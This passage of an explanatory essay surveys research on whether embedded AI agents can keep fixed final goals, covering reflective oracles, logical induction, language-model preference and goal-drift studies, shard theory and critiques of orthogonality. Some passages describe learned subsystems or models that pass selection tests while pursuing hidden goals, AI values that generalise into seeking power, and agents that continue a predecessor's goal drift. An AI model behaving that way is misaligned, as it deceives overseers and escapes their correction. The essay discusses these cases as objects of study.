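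The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that the agent never faces such traps. Demski and colleagues criticise their own proof because the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. A third theorem sets a higher standard for the agent's reasoning about its own decisions, but applies only if the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a preliminary attempt to remove this requirement. Under its conditions, the agent may overestimate the benefit of modifying itself at any given time, but the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. One version requires the agent to keep exploring.

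Existing programs that edit themselves rely on tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that rewrite their own code and build on the versions that score best on programming problems. The paper reports a mismatch between a version's score and its potential for further self-improvement. If test scores are a poor guide even to how capable a version's descendants will be, they are weak evidence about what those descendants will pursue.

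### Models that include the agent

An embedded agent has to represent itself before it can trust its future self. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders will see the map and change the route to prove it wrong. Similarly, when two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each runs the other's program, which runs its own, and neither finishes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI can't model even one other AIXI agent, because AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses.

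In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution, the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle, and avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle may give either answer.

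AIXI can then be rebuilt so that its hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. This reflective AIXI is no more powerful than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain agents like it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to define a class of strategies for players who learn about one another. Each player gives some probability to what the others really do. Even when the players don't know the game at first, some of these strategies approach an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

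The same paper constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The construction builds on Self-AIXI, a 2023 design for an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI predicts how it will behave later and chooses the next action that looks best given that prediction, rather than searching through every future plan. To work as intended, it must start with beliefs that give an optimal policy some probability, and reflective oracles can supply such beliefs.

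*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* studies a more direct way to put AIXI into its world. In this variant, joint AIXI, hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so each action becomes evidence about which program is generating the world. This can interfere with learning even in a very simple environment where each percept copies the previous action. For at least one sequence of actions, too irregular for any program to generate, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the copying rule.

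If we rescale the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment that a program can generate, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequence, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in making the agent part of the world, with a model in which it is just a set of bits in the universe's computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* accepts that the model covers every problem of embeddedness, but doubts that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring judge an agent from the standpoint of a designer outside the universe, who chooses which agent to put in it.

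Reflective AIXI still falls well short of an embedded diamond maximiser. It has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve its own hardware or program. Like AIXI, it also maximises rewards, so it would use a delusion box.

### Not knowing what one's beliefs imply

An agent with limited computing power can know the laws of physics and the design of a furnace without knowing whether the furnace will crack. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, because it requires anything that follows from certainties to have a probability of 1, however hard it is to work out. An agent could start with rough probabilities and update them whenever it proved something new, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs might then swing back and forth forever.

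Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices must prevent any trader, which is a program that runs reasonably fast, from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, until somebody calculates a distant digit of π, a sensible price for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7 is about 10 cents. If the price stayed at 20 cents for such digits, a trader could keep selling the bets at a profit. The prices come to match patterns like this one long before anyone has a proof. An agent can use the same method to form beliefs about its own program, including what the program will do later.

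Logical induction is computable, though far too slow to use, and it produces beliefs without choosing actions. Adding the rule "take the action with the highest expected utility" brings back the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is nearly certain it will take the $5 has almost no evidence about what would happen if it took the $10, so its estimate of that action's utility could remain badly wrong. Neither logical induction nor reflective oracles provides a decision procedure together with a proof that an agent with limited computing power that uses it will steer the world towards the states it prefers.

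### Parts with goals of their own

An embedded agent is made of parts, some of which may pursue their own goals. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subsystem to raise money. If the subsystem's only goal is money, it may propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. The diamond maximiser might similarly create a subsystem to design furnaces and find that the subsystem is using up diamond for cutting tools.

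The agent could try to build subsystems whose goals refer back to its own. This is harder when it finds them by searching for whatever does well on a task, because the search may select a program that has its own goal. That goal only has to serve the agent's purpose in the cases used for selection. For example, a search for good pizza makers might find one that just enjoys kneading dough. It would pass every pizza-making test used to select it, but behave differently in situations where kneading dough didn't help make pizza.

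Even if the agent's utility function stayed the same, whether the agent still pursued diamond would depend on how much of its behaviour that function still controlled.

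## Does any known agent have a fixed goal, and would one arise?

We can identify embedded agents without a theory of them. Thermostats, mice, people and firms are all physical parts of the world they act on. If any of them had a fixed goal, that would prove that an embedded agent can have one. If none does, that is weaker evidence that this is impossible, because people may one day build an agent unlike any that exists now.

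### Some familiar agents

The five demands give different results for different agents:

| Agent | Chooses by beliefs and utilities | Preferences concern the world | Preferences stay constant | Preferences survive learning and succession | Moves the world towards them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | Never put to the test | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Only the game | Yes | Never put to the test | Only the game |
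| Mouse | Partly | Disputed | No | Partly | Yes |
| Person | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Firm | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Disputed | Disputed | Not reliably | Not reliably | On many tasks |

A thermostat warms the room and keeps the same setting until somebody turns the dial. But if we put ice on its sensor, it will keep heating a room that is already too hot. It has no model of the room, so it would also keep sending signals to a broken boiler. Learning and self-modification don't change its setting, but only because it can't learn or modify itself.

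AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, comes closer to having a fixed goal. It searches possible sequences of moves for the move most likely to win, and nothing else affects its choice. Its designers fixed the definition of winning, and no discovery about the game can undermine that definition. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the designers added the search on purpose, and that the learned part of such a program plays well without the search.

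It is less clear that animals have goals of this kind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a study of mice in which brain activity tracked the animals' progress through a task. The mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. So a mouse might reliably find cheese without anything in its brain corresponding to a utility function.

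People care about things they will never observe, and they change the world more than any other animal does. But their goals change, and they often welcome this. In nostalgebraist's example, someone loves spaceships at eight, studies astronautical engineering at eighteen and is happily researching an abstract area of physics at thirty. Firms change their goals too, sometimes at great cost. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, trying to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next.

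In a 2023 survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, experts judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent, ranking a single ant as the most coherent and a human as the least. A critic objected that the experts may have been scoring simplicity. An ant in an unfamiliar place might repeat its usual movements, whereas a person can find new ways to reach the same end. The survey is therefore better evidence that intelligent agents have complicated goals than that their goals conflict.

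### Do language models' choices fit one utility function?

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and a language-model agent uses one to choose actions over many steps. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They had 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders.

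To allow for inconsistent answers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model chooses x about 92 per cent of the time.

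This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Choosing at random would produce cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. The outcomes concerned religion, animals, countries and policy. For each model and subject, a single set of utilities predicted at least 88.9 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and the average was 94.4 per cent. The paper then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour and found what its full title calls a "utility-behavior gap". A model can therefore state consistent preferences between outcomes without those preferences working as incentives.

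Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test and found that a single ranking was not enough. They tested seven models (DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B). Each model compared every pair of items in four lists of 50, choosing which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma.

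Suppose a model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, it must choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

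These results are compatible with the high accuracy of a single ranking. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, the ranking A, B, C predicts its usual answer to every question. But the 70 per cent figure breaks the rule, which in this case requires at least 90 per cent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also describes a weaker standard, which only requires each choice to agree with the ranking at least half the time.

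The rule is also stricter than the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets the spread of utilities differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The model will choose A over B almost always, but A over C only about 75 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. But their formula can't produce a cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's answers, because under it the model always chooses the outcome with the higher average more than half the time.

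Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent, and that its combined answers therefore form cycles. They estimated the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight. For the runaway car, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for human respondents. In tests on artificial data, their method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, so the highest figures are the least certain.

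Several rankings can't fully explain the intransitive answers. The estimated number of rankings was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet the answers were still intransitive. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about four rankings for half-lives, although every isotope has only one half-life. Some of the inconsistency in the moral answers may therefore come from unreliable judgement instead of competing goals. The models in this study were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increases with size.

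### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

Consistent answers to separate questions don't show that an agent will pursue the same goal throughout a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents do this, using tasks in which different goals required incompatible actions, so each action was evidence of which goal the agent was pursuing. The agents worked through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Some faced competing goals in their environment, and some first had to pursue another goal as a means to the assigned one. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to change course, though some kept to their goals much better than others.

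*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most state-of-the-art models resisted such pressure better. The researchers told them to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. But when a model was given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted and had to continue from there, it often continued the drift. A model's ability to prioritise the right instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would drift.

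This is a small-scale failure of succession. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from its input text, which may include its predecessor's mistakes. A goal written into a program as a formula could not be reinterpreted in this way. The experiments also measure only drift from the assigned goal, so they can't rule out that some other goal stayed constant, such as continuing whatever pattern the record contains.

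### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

A goal that nobody assigned is harder to detect. One measure, from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), is how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it maximises a given utility function. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores highly, unlike one that wanders at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measures depend on how researchers describe the situation. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall into it whichever way it goes, even if it wanders at random. Its behaviour then can't show whether reaching the black hole is its goal. Even with ordinary cheese, the mouse might take the same route whether it wants that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. To tell these goals apart, we would have to change the situation, for example by swapping one piece of cheese for another,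 and there would always be another distinction to test.

An agent may also fail because it lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. It estimates these abilities from smaller tasks and compares them with the model's performance on a larger one. For example, a model that could take many measurements to get an accurate estimate, but takes only one, is less goal-directed than one that takes them all. This method separates a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of ability, but the researchers still have to choose the goal.

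Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations, partly because a model with unwanted goals might behave well whenever doing so served those goals. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers it had learned. It did no better than chance.

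The paper concludes that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. The experiment is too narrow to establish this, because the networks only sorted data points into two groups, and the second program received their weights but not their internal activity. The objection about granularity is stronger, because it applies however good the instruments are. It would not apply in the same way to an agent whose designers wrote its utility function, since they could state which distinctions the function makes.

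### Why would nothing in the mind change the goal?

None of these agents clearly meets all five demands, yet many theorists expect advanced AI to have a fixed final goal. Nostalgebraist asks why they expect this, and criticises a picture in which an outer "wrapper" contains the goal and controls how the agent uses its abilities. The agent may learn and improve its abilities, but nothing it learns can change the goal.

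The wrapper doesn't explain why the agent is good at anything. A paperclip maximiser that plays excellent chess does so because it has learned to plan chess moves, and the goal of making paperclips doesn't help it choose them. Since the same skills could serve many goals, nostalgebraist sees no reason they should need a permanent one. Humans became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a wrapper. He adds that arguments for consistent preferences usually assume that these don't change over time. He also says that the argument that agents protect their goals explains only why an agent that already has a wrapper would keep it.

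DragonGod goes further in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, arguing that strong coherence doesn't occur in humans or other animals and is unlikely to emerge from deep learning. An agent is strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states. Evolution has a single criterion of success, but it produced many separate motives. Play, friendship and fear helped the ancestors of today's mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals now seem to value play and friendship for their own sake.

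DragonGod prefers "shard theory", which describes values as influences on decisions that are stronger in some contexts than in others. Rewards strengthen the influences that led to them. A follow-up essay turns this into an argument:

1. People can build sophisticated intelligent systems only through processes of search, such as training, and these processes produce values that depend on context and can change.
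2. A system with such values would not replace them with a single fixed utility function, because it would lose most of what it cares about.
3. So intelligent systems don't tend towards fixed goals, however capable they become.

DragonGod calls these ideas low-confidence speculation. Commenters replied that AlphaZero already pursues one goal without distraction, and that an agent could keep its own changeable values and still build a separate maximiser. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser, which is an objection to building one today. A commenter replied that somebody could put any capable mind inside a loop that scores its plans and carries out the best one. This would be inefficient but possible. However, the loop would need a standard for scoring plans that still worked when the mind's model of the world changed, and nobody has written one even for the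 goal of making diamond.

An agent might also become more consistent without ever having a single goal. According to one commenter, its values could stop interfering with one another through learning, and the agent would then have no reason to replace them with a single function that covers every situation.

### The pressure to be consistent

Grace describes three ways an agent with confused goals might become more consistent. The agent might notice that it is wasting resources and revise its own preferences. Its designers, or the process that selects it, might favour consistency. Or more consistent agents might outcompete it.

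In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades it to $7 a week to add the morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at first and still can't attend the morning classes. If the program prefers both better memberships and saving money, but weighs them differently in each decision, it has a reason to change, even though some utility function would rank this sequence of purchases as ideal.

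She compares this to two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the original. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. She also expects the reformed agent to pursue its ends more forcefully, because it wastes less. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is, and notes that humans still violate the axioms in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

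An agent's preferences can vary over time and still be consistent, however. Grace also describes an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences don't conflict, so it has no obvious internal reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it, if he would refuse to give thirteen blue balls for a red one and finds on Tuesday that the agent has given fifteen.

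In a reply to nostalgebraist, the AI researcher Rob Bensinger gave a reason why changing goals might become stable. He described a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Her human and werewolf selves want different things, so each would like to restrain or cure the other. If neither can win, they may agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. An agent's versions at different times can therefore all prefer a stable goal to endless conflict, even though they disagree about which goal it should be.

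Suppose an agent wants diamonds on odd days and rubies on even days. Every day it destroys its existing stones and makes ten tonnes of the kind it now wants. After 100 days it has ten tonnes of rubies and no diamonds. If its odd-day and even-day versions had agreed on the first day to make five tonnes of each stone every day and destroy nothing, it would have 500 tonnes of each. Both versions would prefer this, although each would rather have 1,000 tonnes of its own favourite.

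The argument requires each version of the agent to care about the whole future and to be able to bind the other versions. If the agent wanted diamonds on odd days only because it liked looking at them on those days, its versions would have less to disagree about. Similarly, the child who loves spaceships may not see becoming a physicist as a loss. If both conditions hold, a fixed goal could arise in an agent that never had one, and it might be a compromise that no earlier version would have chosen for itself.

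### Values that become systematic

Goals might also become simpler through reflection. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to Newton's mechanics turning out to be a special case of general relativity. His clearest example from ethics is utilitarianism. People who start with ordinary moral intuitions may come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which explains many of those intuitions but conflicts with others.

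Pressure towards simplicity would lead an agent to replace many values with one, but what Ngo calls conservatism would lead it to keep the values and goals it already has. Both pressures could operate in neural networks. Training tends to find simple solutions, but it also changes a network gradually, so existing values may persist. Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see them all as instances of gaining power over the world.

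Training can also make an AI's values narrower, which Ngo calls concretization. Suppose an AI learns to value resources in general, then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. Valuing money would now earn just as much reward, and if it is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Ngo also expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than humans, because it will have more room to store complicated values. He doubts that it would simplify its goals so far that it wanted only some tiny molecular shape.

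A commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would choose to value W instead. Even if W summarised X, Y and Z, the agent should treat it only as a shortcut and keep checking it against them. An engineer who wants a gear to turn once a minute doesn't stop wanting this when she learns what the whole machine does.

Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against. Two moral rules may give no answer when they conflict, and someone may not know exactly what counts as lying until she has a broader theory. Making the values more systematic settles these questions but may change the values. In his example, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides honesty matters only for its effects, and starts to lie when lying is useful.

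Ngo accepts that his account is speculative. If he is right, an agent may end up with a simple and stable goal because its earlier goals were unstable. That would answer nostalgebraist's question about where such a goal could come from, but the explanation relies on the kind of feedback that the wrapper is supposed to block. The feedback would have to stop once the goal was simple enough, which Ngo's account doesn't guarantee.

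### Would selection favour some goals over others?

Competition may also affect which goals last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, argues that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but unlikely to emerge from realistic training and competition. It claims that agents whose goals lead directly to greater intelligence, more options and better models of the world will have an advantage over agents with narrow goals left over from training.

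A narrow goal handicaps an agent. The paperclip maximiser has to translate "paperclip" into every new theory of physics it adopts. It has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that this was an accident of training, and it has to reject changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake avoids these handicaps. Even a slight advantage could matter in the long run. If one agent's resources grow by 10 per cent a year and another's by 9.9 per cent, the first will have about two and a half times as much after a thousand years.

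The essay's evidence from human history is that simple drives broadened as people became more capable. For example, an urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe. But one could also describe this as an old drive applied to new things, so it doesn't show that intelligence itself became the goal.

Lumpenspace thinks the strongest objection is that an agent with a narrow goal might win quickly and eliminate its rivals, but replies that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unfamiliar threats. In the discussion, lumpenspace compared such an agent to the British Empire, which helped to produce the Industrial Revolution but later stagnated and broke up. However, the winner could value intelligence only as a means, as lumpenspace admits a paperclip maximiser could do for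 a time. If the winner had no rivals and prevented its own parts from competing, selection between goals would stop.

Selection might not favour intelligence either. A commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple, rapidly changing programs might outcompete a few clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

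Other critics thought the essay had argued against a claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't make. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines the strong form of the thesis as the claim that an intelligent agent can have a given goal with no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. One critic argued that this concerns what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build, not what would emerge from competition. He thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The argument about selection would not apply to a maximiser built in a universe without competitors.

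Lumpenspace lists several findings that would count against the essay's prediction, such as capable models preserving their exact training targets after their model of the world changed greatly, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments. Experiments on goal drift don't yet test the prediction, because they give agents their goals as instructions.

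Even if the prediction is correct, the winning agents might have fixed goals. An agent that always pursued greater intelligence would have a fixed goal, though a different one from making paperclips. But another commenter observed that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, since an agent could explore many branches of mathematics. "More intelligence" would therefore need a more exact definition before an agent could use it to rank every possible future, just as "more diamond" did once there was more than one kind of carbon.

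## Is a fixed final goal the wrong way to describe a rational agent?

No known agent clearly has a fixed goal, perhaps because the description doesn't suit rational agents. Some theorists argue that an agent's values can't be separated from its beliefs. Others think that rational people act from practices and have no final goals, or that reasoning changes people's ends as well as their means.

### Values that depend on intelligence

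According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent. Jessica Taylor takes this to imply that an agent's program need only be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. She calls the opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence increases, the diagonality thesis. Her obliqueness thesis is that both are false, because agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge as they reason and values that reasoning doesn't change.

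One of her arguments starts from the cost of computation:

1. Exact maximisation of expected utility takes too much computation in a complex world, so agents of limited intelligence have beliefs and preferences that are far from the ideal.
2. Preferences far from the ideal expose an agent to money pumps, so highly intelligent agents will come close to it.
3. An agent's preferences therefore tend to change as its intelligence grows.

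The second premise relies on the disputed claim that money pumps support all the axioms. The conclusion is also about the form of an agent's preferences more than their content. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser satisfy the axioms equally well, so becoming more consistent needn't push an agent towards either goal. One commenter asked why a limited agent's goals should have to be tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that she meant something closer to an animal that can't value mathematical beauty because it can't do mathematics. But this limits what simple minds can want, and a more intelligent agent could still understand a simple goal.

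Taylor also argues that the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary. Suppose two agents can dig for diamond in the north or the south, and there are two theories of the local geology. The first agent gives each theory a probability of 1/2 and values every tonne of diamond at 1. The second gives theory 1 a probability of 2/3, but values a tonne at only 1/2 if theory 1 is true.

| Site | Tonnes if theory 1 is true | Tonnes if theory 2 is true | Expected utility for the first agent | Expected utility for the second agent |
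|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| South | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The second agent's expected utilities are always two-thirds of the first's, so the two agents make the same choices. But suppose the second agent reconsiders its evidence and also settles on a probability of 1/2. Its expected utility is then 2.5 for digging in the north and 2.75 for digging in the south, so it digs in the south. What it does after reflection therefore depends on which of its attitudes count as beliefs and so are open to correction. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from intractability. It has little force against an agent whose designers stored its probabilities and utilities separately.

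She doubts, however, that a capable agent with limited resources would have such a tidy design. She models such an agent with logical induction, the market for bets on mathematical statements. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that a given proof system can neither prove nor refute them. A logical inductor's probabilities for these statements can settle at different values, so they don't converge on a single answer as the diagonality thesis would require. But they don't stay fixed either, because the inductor keeps adjusting them to fit its other beliefs. If an agent represented utility with a symbol in the same language, its judgements about utility would shift in the same way. Designers could try to keep the utility function out of the market, but they would still have to connect it to concepts that the market revises.

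### When the old concepts don't fit

Taylor's argument from ontological change applies even to an agent with a separate utility function:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they adopt more realistic ontologies.
2. It is most natural to state a utility function in terms of a particular ontology.
3. Nobody knows a satisfactory way to carry a utility function from an old ontology to a new one.
4. An agent's utility function therefore tends to change with its intelligence.

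The third premise would be false if new theories only added detail to old ones. Taylor compares the usual situation to discovering that a house has more rooms than someone thought, connected differently, so the old floor plan has to be warped to fit the new one. Newtonian mechanics has to be warped in a similar way to fit relativity. An agent could choose the translation with the least warping, as de Blanc's method does, but Taylor asks why anyone should trust that particular measure of warping. Choosing it looks to her more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality.

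A commenter replied that a general method for moving between ontologies may still exist, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence against it. Taylor says a satisfactory method would change her mind. Her argument shows that a fixed goal needs such a method, but not that the method is impossible.

The best reply to the obliqueness thesis as a whole is that very different goals are possible even if intelligence and values are only partly independent. Taylor accepts this, and rejects the diagonality thesis partly because something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible to her. She guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, while a commenter suggested 60 degrees, though she admits it is unclear what question such a number would answer. Any angle above zero allows two highly intelligent agents to want different things. But this reply doesn't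 establish that either agent has a fixed goal, since both might have changed their goals many times before ending up with different ones.

### Acting from a practice

In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer makes the more radical claim that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He thinks people act rationally when they fit their actions to practices.

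The philosopher John Rawls used the word "practice" in 1955 for activities that resemble games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, such a practice has its own statuses, standards and reasons. For example, nobody can hit a home run without playing baseball. In squash, if the opponent's head is between the racquet and the ball, a player has a reason to stop and replay the point, even though hitting the opponent would win it.

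Grietzer adds that a practice sustains and develops itself. He defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which doing well now reliably helps people do well later. His examples include art, friendship, athletics and romance, but he discusses mathematics in most detail, drawing on the mathematician Terence Tao. For Tao, the best mathematics is part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones, as well as meeting separate criteria such as rigour or elegance. Mathematicians continually debate and update their idea of what is good for their field.

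The argument runs as follows:

1. Activities such as mathematics and friendship are clear examples of rational activity.
2. In these activities, what counts as acting well depends partly on what came before and what the action will lead to, and people revise the standard as they apply it.
3. No result that someone could specify in advance is the final purpose of everything else in the activity.
4. People can therefore act rationally without a final goal.

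Grietzer sums up this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person spreads kindness by being kind. Grietzer thinks the best mathematical work is usually also roughly the work that most benefits mathematics. An exception would be if a billionaire promised the field $100 billion for Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, to do some long division by hand. Lurie's calculations would benefit mathematics enormously without being good mathematics.

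People who act from practices still have goals in an ordinary sense. The philosopher Candace Vogler holds that when people have a reason to do something, it is always or almost always a step towards completing what they are doing. Someone chops nuts because she is making a salad, and the action ends when the salad is ready. But Vogler also thinks that a person can tie her shoes without any large-scale idea of the good. Her view therefore implies that rational people have goals, but allows that they may have no final goal.

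### What redescription loses

The obvious reply to Grietzer is that a practice is a preference over histories, because a utility function on histories can fit any policy. Grietzer concedes this in a footnote, but says the function would look unnatural and use concepts that involve complicated relations between actions and outcomes.

The utility function would have to depend on how the agent brings outcomes about. For example, mathematicians might eventually prove the same theorems in two histories, but in the first a mathematician wins support for her approach by publishing a good proof, and in the second she bribes the referees. A function that counts only theorems assigns both histories the same utility, while one that fits the practice of mathematics has to rank the first higher. Grietzer makes a similar point about science, citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that a community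 of scientists who each tried to maximise truth would resort to fraud.

A complete utility function also has to rank outcomes that people engaged in the practice never need to compare. Suppose Aristotle's work is among the best philosophy ever written. Should someone who values philosophy fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce classical Greece? Would a second copy be worth as much as the first? Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A philosopher deciding what to write only has to compare ways in which philosophy might develop from here. Redescribing the practice as maximising a utility function replaces this limited set of comparisons with a ranking of all possible histories, and the practice gives no reason to adopt most of that ranking.

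Describing an agent by a fixed goal also suggests that its standards are available from the start. On Grietzer's account, the best standards of a practice are partly defined by the sequence of standards that people reach while trying to do good work. We could write a fixed function that refers to "whatever standards mathematicians will eventually reach", but a mathematician couldn't consult it without first working out how mathematics will develop. Grietzer allows that a godlike optimiser might find out by simulating whole civilisations.

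Redescribing an agent as maximising a utility function can even make it impossible for the agent to do badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* reports the objection that a requirement nobody could break isn't really a requirement. If we choose a utility function to fit everything a mathematician does, it will fit her careless proofs as well as her good ones, whereas the practice of mathematics supplies a standard by which the careless ones are failures.

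A designer could still build an agent around a formula inspired by practices, and Grietzer sketches one. An action's utility is the sum of two parts. If the practice is kindness, the first part depends on how kind the action itself is, and the second on the expected total kindness of the agent's later actions. Both parts are bounded, and the second has tighter bounds. Suppose the first can reach 10 and the second only 3. The agent can comfort someone, which scores 9 + 1 = 10, or treat him harshly in a way that will make the agent much kinder for years, which scores 0 + 3 = 3. It comforts him, whereas an agent that cared only about total kindness might choose to be harsh.

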